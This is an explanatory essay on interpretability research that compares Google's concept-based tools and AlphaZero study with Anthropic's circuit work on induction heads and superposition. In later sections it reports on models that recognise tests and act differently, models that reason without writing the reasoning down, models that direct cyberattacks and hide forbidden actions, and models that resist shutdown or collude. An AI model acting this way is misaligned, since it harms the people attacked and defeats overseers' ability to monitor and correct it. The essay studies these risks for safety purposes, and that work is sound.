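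The filter for novelty tested whether a concept was easier to build from directions typical of AlphaZero's games or from directions typical of grandmasters' games. If *u*ᵢ are *k* directions from the human games and *a*ᵢ are *k* directions from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

where the researchers choose the coefficients β and γ to make each error as small as possible. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those left. Out of every 1,000 original concepts, about 17 would survive both filters.

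A positive score doesn't prove that a concept is new to people. The score may favour AlphaZero's directions because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, and grandmasters know things that seldom appear in their own games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective.

They then worked with four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

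| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

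All four players improved, but the study is too small to show how much they learned. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but an ordinary calculation across the 13 concepts would give at least about 0.32 with those results. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, though much less certain.

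A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong, and so looked harder for unusual ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, even though the researchers divided them at random. A better test would have shown some players AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions, much as the researchers did with the student network. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

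The players' comments suggest they found the ideas worthwhile. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". But the researchers had trouble explaining what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, and warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concept. A player could therefore learn to use a concept that nobody could completely describe.

### New words and conversations with models

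Chess players can learn from examples, but Kim thought people might need new words for other subjects. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argued that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so forcing a machine's concepts into existing words will distort them. It proposed inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

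As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both are useful, but people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration supports the proposal to teach models human concepts more than it supports the proposal to learn concepts from models. The grandmaster study comes closer to learning from a model, though it produced no new words.

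In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) also proposed letting the model do some of the teaching. During a conversation, a language model would work out what the user understands and adapt its explanations, while the user gradually builds a better picture of the model. The grandmasters, by contrast, saw the same kind of answer whether or not they had understood the last one.

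This approach is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so the same model may give good explanations to one person and poor ones to another. The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and her co-authors, who included Neel Nanda, acknowledged that it was less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might try to deceive the user.

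## The contrasting case of Anthropic's transformer circuits

McGrath and colleagues left the precise algorithms inside AlphaZero for later work. A month after their preprint, a team at Anthropic that included Chris Olah, formerly of Google Brain, published an attempt to recover such algorithms from much smaller networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compared the task to the way a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". A binary contains compiled instructions that a machine can run but people can hardly read. The team saw a neural network's weights as similar to those instructions and wanted to work back from them to the algorithm.

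Their stated reason was safety. Developers and users often discover what a large model can do, including harmful things, years after its training. Reverse engineering might explain such problems more systematically, and perhaps help anticipate "the safety problems of powerful future models". A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) added more specific worries in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Some abilities appear abruptly during training, so a dangerous one might too. A model that learns from the text it is reading is also harder to predict after a long text, and a future model might use such learning to carry out hidden optimization without any change to its weights.

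### From word pairs to a two-step algorithm

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP block. In the small models, each token has a vector, and every attention head reads from some tokens' vectors and adds its result to others. Because the results add up, the team could multiply out the weights along each path from an input token to an output score and examine the paths separately.

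With no attention layers, a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A single layer lets it look back. If *a* is an earlier token, *b* the current one and *c* a possible next one, a head's effect on *c* behaves roughly like

*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *f*₁(*a*, *b*) × *f*₂(*a*, *c*)

where *f*₁ measures how strongly the head looks from *b* back to *a*, and *f*₂ how much *a* then raises the score of *c*. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then *f*₁ is high for "in" and "at", and *f*₂ is high for "mind" and "bay", so the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found such errors in the weights. LIT could have shown a developer that a model made this mistake, but the weights show why it can't avoid it.

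Even so, the table of one attention head's effects on the next token had about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, because its workings were no longer mysterious but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

The two-layer models contained something closer to a program. When token A is followed by token B and A later appears again, a pair of attention heads in different layers makes B more likely to come next. For example, if each word and the full stop count as one token, the pair makes "Dursley" more likely to come next after "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs".

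1. In the first layer, a head at each position looks at the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the position's vector. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query vector *q* from the latest "Mrs" and compares it with a key vector *k*ⱼ from each position *j*. Training has set the weights so that *q* matches keys that record "Mrs" as the previous token.
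3. The head looks mostly at the position with the best match, "Dursley", and copies that token's identity forward, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

The share of attention that goes to position *j* is exp(*q · k*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q · k*ᵢ). If the matching key scores 6 and the others score 0, the matching position gets a share of exp(6) / (exp(6) + *n* − 1), where *n* is the number of positions.

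| Position | Token | Previous token recorded by the first head | Attention from the second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0.2% |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | 99.0% |
| 3 | smiled | Dursley | 0.2% |
| 4 | . | smiled | 0.2% |
| 5 | Mrs | . | 0.2% |

The algorithm needs two layers because a key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position. It can work even if the model never saw the words together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of ordinary language couldn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

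The example also shows a weakness of the attention displays in LIT and similar tools. A display of the second head would correctly show that it attended to "Dursley", but not that it depended on another head to find that word.

### Evidence that induction heads drive learning from context

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

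Anthropic's researchers followed 34 transformers through training and scored how much better each one predicted tokens late in a text than early in it. The score was below 0.15 at first, then jumped to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, late in the text as early in it. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never improved much on this score.

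The changes in individual predictions also fit the induction-head explanation. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "The Dursleys" after the jump, because the name had appeared earlier. But they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head should, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

Two changes happening together might still have a common cause, so the team intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it:

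*k*′ⱼ = σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This replaces the first head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. The team also removed attention heads one at a time in small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

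Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by the type of model.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

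The grades in the last column seem a little too high. The team had no removal experiments for its full-scale models. It also had as few as 15 snapshots of their training, so two changes could easily seem to happen at the same time. The team also raised the possibility that the models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

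Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so a head that copies them will improve the in-context learning score a good deal. That doesn't show that the same head lets a model learn a new task, such as translation, from a few examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues observed induction heads completing more abstract patterns, but they called the overall case circumstantial. They published it partly to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it isn't conclusive.

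### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues had made little progress with MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters, because they needed neurons with clear individual meanings and had found few. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, offered an explanation for why such neurons were rare, which is also relevant to the BERT neurons that appear to have several meanings. Martin Wattenberg, PAIR's co-founder, co-wrote the paper with Harvard as his affiliation.

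The explanation is superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. The features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer turns negative results into zero, it recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

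If the first two features are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the layer recovers those two features at half strength and the third as 0. If all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron changes with all three features.

The researchers trained small networks to compress a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks packed in more of them, which caused some interference between them. This packing, called superposition, became the main argument for sparse autoencoders, which try to recover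 the separate features.

The experiment shows that networks can do this, but not how much large ones rely on it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the startup Goodfire, argues that the early evidence from real networks was mistaken, including a case that he and Olah found in 2019. In an image classifier, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. But Cammarata says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons.

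Cammarata retrained the same type of classifier with a newer architecture and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function (he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately). When a neuron seems to have several functions, they are often related. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

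He presents this as a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it has interested OpenAI's chief executive. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Given the BERT study, they would also be more informative if compared with the same judgments for random directions.

### Users, bias and peer review

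The induction-head papers are intended only for other researchers. Neither team tested whether the explanations helped anyone predict a model's behaviour or make a better decision, or compared how a model treats different groups of people. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some attention heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns. Anthropic's team used these heads as an example of why "copying" is difficult to define, whereas PAIR's researchers examined pronouns with LIT to look for bias against women.

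Anthropic published both papers on its own website instead of in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* welcomed the "interestingly novel format" of the first, which came with a set of YouTube videos. A bug in the team's software had distorted a diagram of how strongly the heads in the two layers interact, so the team posted a corrected version on the web page with an explanation. Members of the team have since also published in ordinary venues. For example, the survey by Sharkey and colleagues appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

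### Whether the work scaled and helped with safety

Critics often object that results from tiny models never led to an understanding of large ones, or to anything useful for safety. Elhage and colleagues had themselves estimated that attention alone would explain less than a third of a normal model's parameters. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on the problem. The critiques it lists include *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and the announcement that Google DeepMind's team was giving up ambitious reverse engineering.

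Anthropic's researchers can reply that they now trace some computations in commercial models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to chance.

They traced the drop to attention heads, using the same kind of query and key analysis as in 2021. Features that detect harm affected the keys, a refusal feature affected the query, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. This is much better evidence than a plausible description of the feature, because behaviour changed as predicted. But the result covers only one narrow behaviour, and Goel and colleagues asked readers to treat it like preliminary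 experiments shared at a lab meeting.

The uses of interpretability that have most impressed other safety researchers don't require a full account of how a model works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for their new approach with a motivating example from Anthropic. Jack Lindsey's team there had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this recognition can make good behaviour in a test misleading. Researchers can steer a model this way once they have a direction that represents the concept, without understanding the algorithm that uses it.

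By December 2026, Lindsey was explaining Anthropic's change of priorities with reasons that would have been hard to foresee in 2021. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Claude and other models have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. The team now works on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

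This keeps the 2021 aim of explaining safety problems but drops the idea that complete reverse engineering has to come first. It also makes the need for interpretability clearer than its success. One of the newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It averages Jacobians, which are tables of derivatives like the gradients in TCAV but for many outputs at once. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in the text corrupted the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, which more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

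In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual MLP neurons with other methods on practical safety tasks in open-weight models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found for sparse autoencoders. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which someone who checked only the model's answers could easily miss.

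## What the cases share and why the two agendas diverged

Researchers at Google and Anthropic both studied trained networks and their activations. The table compares the six Google cases with Anthropic's work on circuits.

| Case | Model studied | Intended reader | Harm in view | Kind of evidence | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Image classifiers, including one that grades eye disease | Analysts and experts with little knowledge of machine learning | Bias and medical errors | How a class score responds to a concept | Scores match a known answer and make sense to an expert |
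| SMILY | An image network used for medical search | Pathologists | Search results that don't help with a diagnosis | Blind ratings and a study of 12 pathologists | More useful results without worse diagnoses |
| LIT | Models that classify, interpret or summarise text | Engineers and researchers | Errors and gender bias | Edited inputs, accuracy by group, saliency maps | An engineer finds a likely cause of an error |
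| BERT illusion | BERT | Researchers | False explanations | Annotators' judgments and word counts in four datasets | A pattern holds in every dataset |
| Planted signals | Classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds | Engineers deciding whether to deploy a model | Hidden reliance on a spurious correlation | Models with known faults and a study of 200 people | People detect a fault they did not expect |
| AlphaZero | A self-taught chess network | Researchers and chess players | No particular harm | Linear probes throughout training, and an expert's analysis | Probes recover human concepts |
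| Transformer circuits | Language models, mostly small | Researchers | Dangerous behaviour in powerful future models | Weights, attention patterns and removal of attention heads | An algorithm accounts for what the model does |

Researchers at Google and Anthropic used overlapping kinds of evidence. Both groups looked for meaningful directions among activations, and both changed something and observed the effect. The BERT and AlphaZero studies were mainly for researchers and no product depended on them, so they have more in common with the circuits papers than with SMILY. The clearest difference between the companies is that only Anthropic's team gave dangerous behaviour in powerful future models as a reason for the work.

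### Kim's two branches of interpretability

Kim divided the field differently in a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. In one branch, interpretability for science, researchers treat a neural network as an object of study and run experiments to learn its "gory details". Her main interest was the other branch, interpretability for responsible AI, in which people need to understand "just enough to safely use the tool".

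The interviewer asked how anyone could have confidence in a system they didn't fully understand. Kim compared this to using a chain saw to cut down a tree in her backyard. She doesn't fully know how the saw works, but she can learn from its manual what to be careful of so that she doesn't cut her finger. She would much rather use it than a handsaw, which is easier to understand but would take five hours.

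The chain saw analogy works well for a tool whose dangers were found before the manual was written, but a neural network can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Kim answered that experts often know what to look for. A doctor might notice that a cancer model gives positive results for many images with a bluish tint, then use TCAV to test whether "blue" affects the model's predictions. This still depends on the doctor noticing the tint. Unlike a chain saw, some language models also now behave differently when someone is testing them.

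Kim's two branches describe how deeply researchers try to understand a model, and they don't match the division between Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's team did detailed science for safety reasons. Kim moved towards the scientific branch with the AlphaZero work and her 2022 ICLR keynote, without adopting Anthropic's reasons.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

One explanation for the divergence is that Google's researchers worried about harm AI was already doing, while Anthropic's researchers wrote about models that did not exist yet. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) begins with bias in systems for loans, hiring, face recognition and scoring the severity of disease, and with serious accidents involving self-driving cars. Google's researchers also used TCAV and LIT to look for bias.

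But the timing of the harm may matter less than its cause. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) concentrated on misuse, where a person uses a capable model to do damage, and misalignment, where the model applies its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. They left out the risk that a model does an important task incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness are most relevant to that risk.

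Most of the harm in the Google cases is of the kind they left out. An arthritis detector that relies on a hospital's tag performs poorly, and making it more accurate on new patients would help. The misaligned models that worry safety researchers most may perform very well and be more dangerous for that reason, so making them more capable could make the problem worse.

The division isn't complete. Elhage and colleagues also wanted to explain problems in existing models, and Kim was also thinking about the long run. She told Quanta Magazine that humankind might eventually give up on AI, out of fear or lack of evidence, as it had on the expert systems of the 1980s. Her long-term worry was therefore about losing the benefits of AI, whereas Anthropic worried that people would lose control of it. The AlphaZero and BERT studies addressed neither worry directly, so this explanation fits the projects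 about medicine and bias better than it fits the rest.

### Users and auditors

The two groups also had different readers. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand. They expected the right explanation to depend on that person's expertise and available time. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside needs to understand it quickly, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have hours or days.

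This helps to explain the choice of methods. A doctor can use a TCAV score or a slider during a consultation. Elhage and colleagues could spend months on a two-layer model because nobody needed their results to make an immediate decision.

Several of the Google papers were for other researchers, and few specialist auditors existed to read Anthropic's, so it is less accurate to say that Google wrote for users and Anthropic for auditors. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues still described the supply of independent auditors as under-developed. Google's side was also already thinking about outside inspection. Kim and Doshi-Velez pointed out that many explanation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an agency with limited access could use these methods to investigate the model.

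Their auditor checks whether a system behaves as its maker promised. An auditor concerned about misalignment must also consider that the model may behave well only because it recognizes the audit. Checking for this requires evidence from inside the model, so an auditor's methods depend on the harm in question as well as on who does the checking.

### Classifiers and general-purpose models

A classifier has a fixed task and a score for each class, which makes it fairly clear what needs explaining. A researcher can ask whether stripes affect the zebra score and whether they should. A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of classes. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might produce such a model with dangerous skills, such as deception or weapons design, without looking for them, and that it could be risky even in a seemingly harmless setting. A method that starts from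 a known class and a chosen concept is poorly suited to finding a skill nobody thought to ask about.

But researchers at both companies did not always keep to this division. PAIR studied BERT and used LIT on T5, which writes text, while Olah had begun his circuits work with image classifiers. The language models in Anthropic's first circuits paper were also simpler than BERT. The team chose them hoping that what it learned would apply to much larger models.

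The history of the field is also evidence against a simple link between the kind of model and the method used to study it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Interpretability research on images mostly used saliency maps, so reverse engineering was a new approach there. Language researchers, however, had been studying neurons, attention heads and activations for years. When Olah's team turned to language, its methods and goals continued work that others had started.

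### How much an explanation can leave out

TCAV's inventors accepted from the start that an explanation would be incomplete. Kim and colleagues described an interpretation as a function

*g*: *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ

where *E*ₘ is the space of the model's internal states and *E*ₕ is a space of human concepts. They wrote that *g* need not be perfect. It may fail to explain parts of the model, and it can't cover every concept that people have.

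It is easy to see how much such a function might miss. Suppose a layer has 512 units and a doctor cares about three concepts, with directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. A simple linear explanation of the activations *h* would be

*g*(*h*) = (*h* · *v*₁, *h* · *v*₂, *h* · *v*₃)

If *u* is perpendicular to all three directions, then *g*(*h* + *u*) = *g*(*h*). As long as the three concepts are distinct, there are 509 independent directions like *u*. Changing the activations along any of them could change the model's output without changing the explanation.

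Measuring only three directions in the activations may be acceptable for a doctor who wants to know how strongly three clinical signs are present. It isn't enough to rule out a hidden goal, which could lie in the other 509 directions. Researchers worried about deception therefore have a good reason to attempt full reverse engineering, while people with a narrower question have a good reason not to.

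Google's researchers, like Anthropic's, cared about whether explanations were true as well as whether they were useful. When Quanta Magazine asked Kim whether TCAV was about creating trust, she said no. She explained that people are gullible and it is easy to make them trust something, whereas interpretability is "about revealing the truth". Her tests of saliency maps and PAIR's study of BERT were attempts to find explanations that looked convincing but weren't true.

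Anthropic's explanations were incomplete as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers now reserve the word "mechanistic" for an account that covers every step from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of an explanation. A full one would also cover how the model recognizes a repeating pattern and how it turns the copied token into a prediction.

The disagreement was therefore about what an explanation could safely leave out. This disagreement and the difference in the kind of harm researchers worried about are the best-supported reasons for the divergence, and they are closely related. A partial explanation can be enough when the danger is a known type of mistake, but researchers have more reason to examine everything when the danger is something a capable model might conceal.

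### Google's products and Anthropic's founding purpose

Google also had practical reasons to prefer methods like TCAV. When the interviewer asked Kim why developers didn't build interpretable models in the first place, she answered that many models were already being used for important things, adding, "We have a lot of them at Google!" To anyone who proposed replacing one, she said, "Well, good luck with that." Kim and Doshi-Velez made the same point about big companies with years of accumulated code and expertise. They also noted that sharing an interpretable model might expose trade secrets.

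Regulation was another reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim called better research urgent because they believed European law would soon require explanations for automated decisions that significantly affected people. By 2021, they were writing about litigation and legislation in general. They thought the public and its representatives should decide what "safe" or "fair" meant, and technologists should supply ways to check whether a system met those standards.

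PAIR's background in design also shaped its work. In 2017 Wattenberg and Viégas asked what would happen if people imagined AI "as a material to design with". They compared it to computer graphics, which had made new kinds of interfaces possible. A group that thinks this way will naturally build sliders and visual tools. Researchers at Microsoft and IBM, which also had established products and customers, took a similar human-centered approach.

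Still, employers don't fully explain their researchers' interests. Kim had already written her doctoral thesis on interactive and interpretable models at MIT, and Wattenberg and Viégas had worked on visualisation before Google hired them. The TCAV paper mentions growing demand for explainable machine learning, but no particular regulator or customer. Google also paid for the AlphaZero study, which had no obvious commercial use. It seems more likely that Google hired people whose interests suited its needs than that its needs created those interests. Anthropic, which was founded because of concerns about safety, would have attracted people in much the same way.

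### People who left Google

Olah left Google Brain in 2018 and helped found Anthropic in 2021, so by then the best-known advocate of reverse engineering networks for safety was working elsewhere. If others who worried about advanced AI also left, the researchers who stayed would on average have been less concerned about it, even if nobody changed their mind.

Departures from Google may have helped keep the two agendas apart, but they did not start the division. Google's agenda had already begun in 2017, before Olah left, when PAIR was announced and the first version of the TCAV paper appeared. People also moved in the other direction. For example, Neel Nanda worked on Anthropic's first circuits paper and later led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

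Google also lost prominent critics of AI's present harms. It dismissed the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, though it described Gebru's departure as a resignation. Gebru had proposed a standard way to document datasets, and Mitchell a similar one for models.

The six Google cases give no evidence that these dismissals affected PAIR's or Kim's research. TCAV, SMILY and LIT were all public before Gebru left. In spring 2021, Kim and Doshi-Velez recommended both women's documentation methods. That August, two members of the Ethical AI team published their study of image captions with Know Your Data, and in 2022 PAIR's Data Cards further developed the idea of documenting datasets. But publications are a poor guide to morale and wouldn't show whether anyone avoided a subject or decided to leave.

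### Whether "non-safety" is a fair label

Kim could reasonably have objected to the label. She told Quanta Magazine that the goal of interpretability is "to tell you if a system is not safe to use". According to her homepage, she also spoke at workshops on safe AI for automated driving in 2019 and 2021. This is safety in the everyday sense of preventing crashes and wrong diagnoses.

Her 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez comes closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. They argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, a problem they called incompleteness. They distinguished it from uncertainty, which engineers can measure, as when they calculate the likely error in an estimate of a missile's position.

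Doshi-Velez and Kim gave several examples of incompleteness. One was safety. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test it completely. Another was a system that optimizes a substitute for the real goal. A medical program might choose the best treatment for lowering cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will follow it, and an explanation could reveal that omission.

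This is very close to the usual argument about misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues a goal that differs from what people meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited a 2016 paper on AI safety led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They also cited Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, but as a source on discrimination. Their own examples were cars, loans and medicine, and they didn't extend the reasoning to advanced AI, though it applies there too.

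By 2023, Kim had co-authored a paper on extreme risks from AI. Shevlane and colleagues defined these by the scale of harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test whether a model seeks power, resists being shut down or can be induced to collude with other AI systems against people, and to delay or pause training if the results were worrying. Kim was one of 21 authors, though, and the paper is weak evidence of her motives in 2021 and 2022.

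The researchers also shared tools. To check that a CAV represented the right concept, Kim and colleagues started with a random image and changed it to move the activations as far as possible in the CAV's direction. The results for "corgi" and "knitted texture" were recognizable as corgis and knitting. They used code for a program named DeepDream, and thanked Olah and two colleagues for letting them use it. This shows that the researchers were on good terms, but not that they shared a purpose.

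The term "non-safety" describes the six projects' main purpose more accurately than it describes the researchers' attitudes. None of the projects set out to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but it would be unfair to conclude that Google's researchers didn't care about safety. Even as a description of purpose, the term groups together a search tool for pathologists and a study of chess, which have little else in common.

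### Separate networks, venues and funding

Researchers can also form separate communities without disagreeing about much. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this happened in language research. One community grew out of computational linguistics. It began holding a popular workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track. The other entered the field from about 2021, largely through the movement to reduce existential risk from AI.

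The newcomers had their own training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which brought in people from outside machine learning. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. Student societies at leading universities discussed existential risk and interpretability over free meals. Some members of the movement opposed publishing their results at all because they feared publication would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

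The boundary between the two communities soon had little to do with technique. In a guide to the field, Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. He counted activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations to see what changes, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Language researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing their methods. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, wrote that *Representation Engineering* had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research.

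This history is about language research rather than Google's interpretability groups, but some of it also applies to them. Google's researchers published at conferences such as ICML, CHI and ICLR and in the journal PNAS, while Anthropic put its papers on its own website. People who read only the conferences and journals, or only the website, would have missed much of the other group's work. The part about funding applies less well, because grants helped newcomers afford to work on circuits, while Google's researchers had salaries and did not depend on grants.

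Publication databases can make the separation look greater than it is. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a large index of academic publications. They found four works from 2014 and 960 from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They warn that such searches miss work on blogs and forums, and papers that use mechanistic methods without the name.

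Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also write that the two communities shared a single goal, AI safety, and cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for this. But Saphra and Wiegreffe are more careful. They say that curiosity and social responsibility motivated both groups, and that many mechanistic researchers were also concerned about catastrophic risk. This last concern separates the two agendas, so calling both "safety" hides the difference.

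### Convergence after 2022

The groups' subjects and methods moved closer together after 2022. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, one of PAIR's interactive essays, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) discussed grokking, which also interested mechanistic researchers. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to get new examples right. The team, which included Wattenberg and Dixon, asked whether larger models do the same.

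Kim also began to test mechanistic ideas. In a 2023 study, she and her co-authors found no correlation between where a language model stored a fact and how well an edit to that fact worked, although some researchers had hoped that locating a fact would help them edit it. Kim had earlier applied the same kind of check to saliency maps.

The clearest example of convergence is a method from Google Research for turning a language model's activations into words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, built it on activation patching, which they called a principal tool of mechanistic interpretability. Their co-authors included Dixon, then PAIR's co-leader, and Adam Pearce, who had worked on the BERT and AlphaZero studies. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has worked out by a certain layer when it reads "Alexander the Great". The method has three steps:

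1. Run the model on the original text and save the vector *h* for the last token at that layer.
2. Start a second run with a different prompt, such as a request for facts about X, and replace the vector at X with *f*(*h*). The function *f* can leave *h* unchanged or translate it for use in another model.
3. Let the second run continue, and read the answer as a description of *h*.

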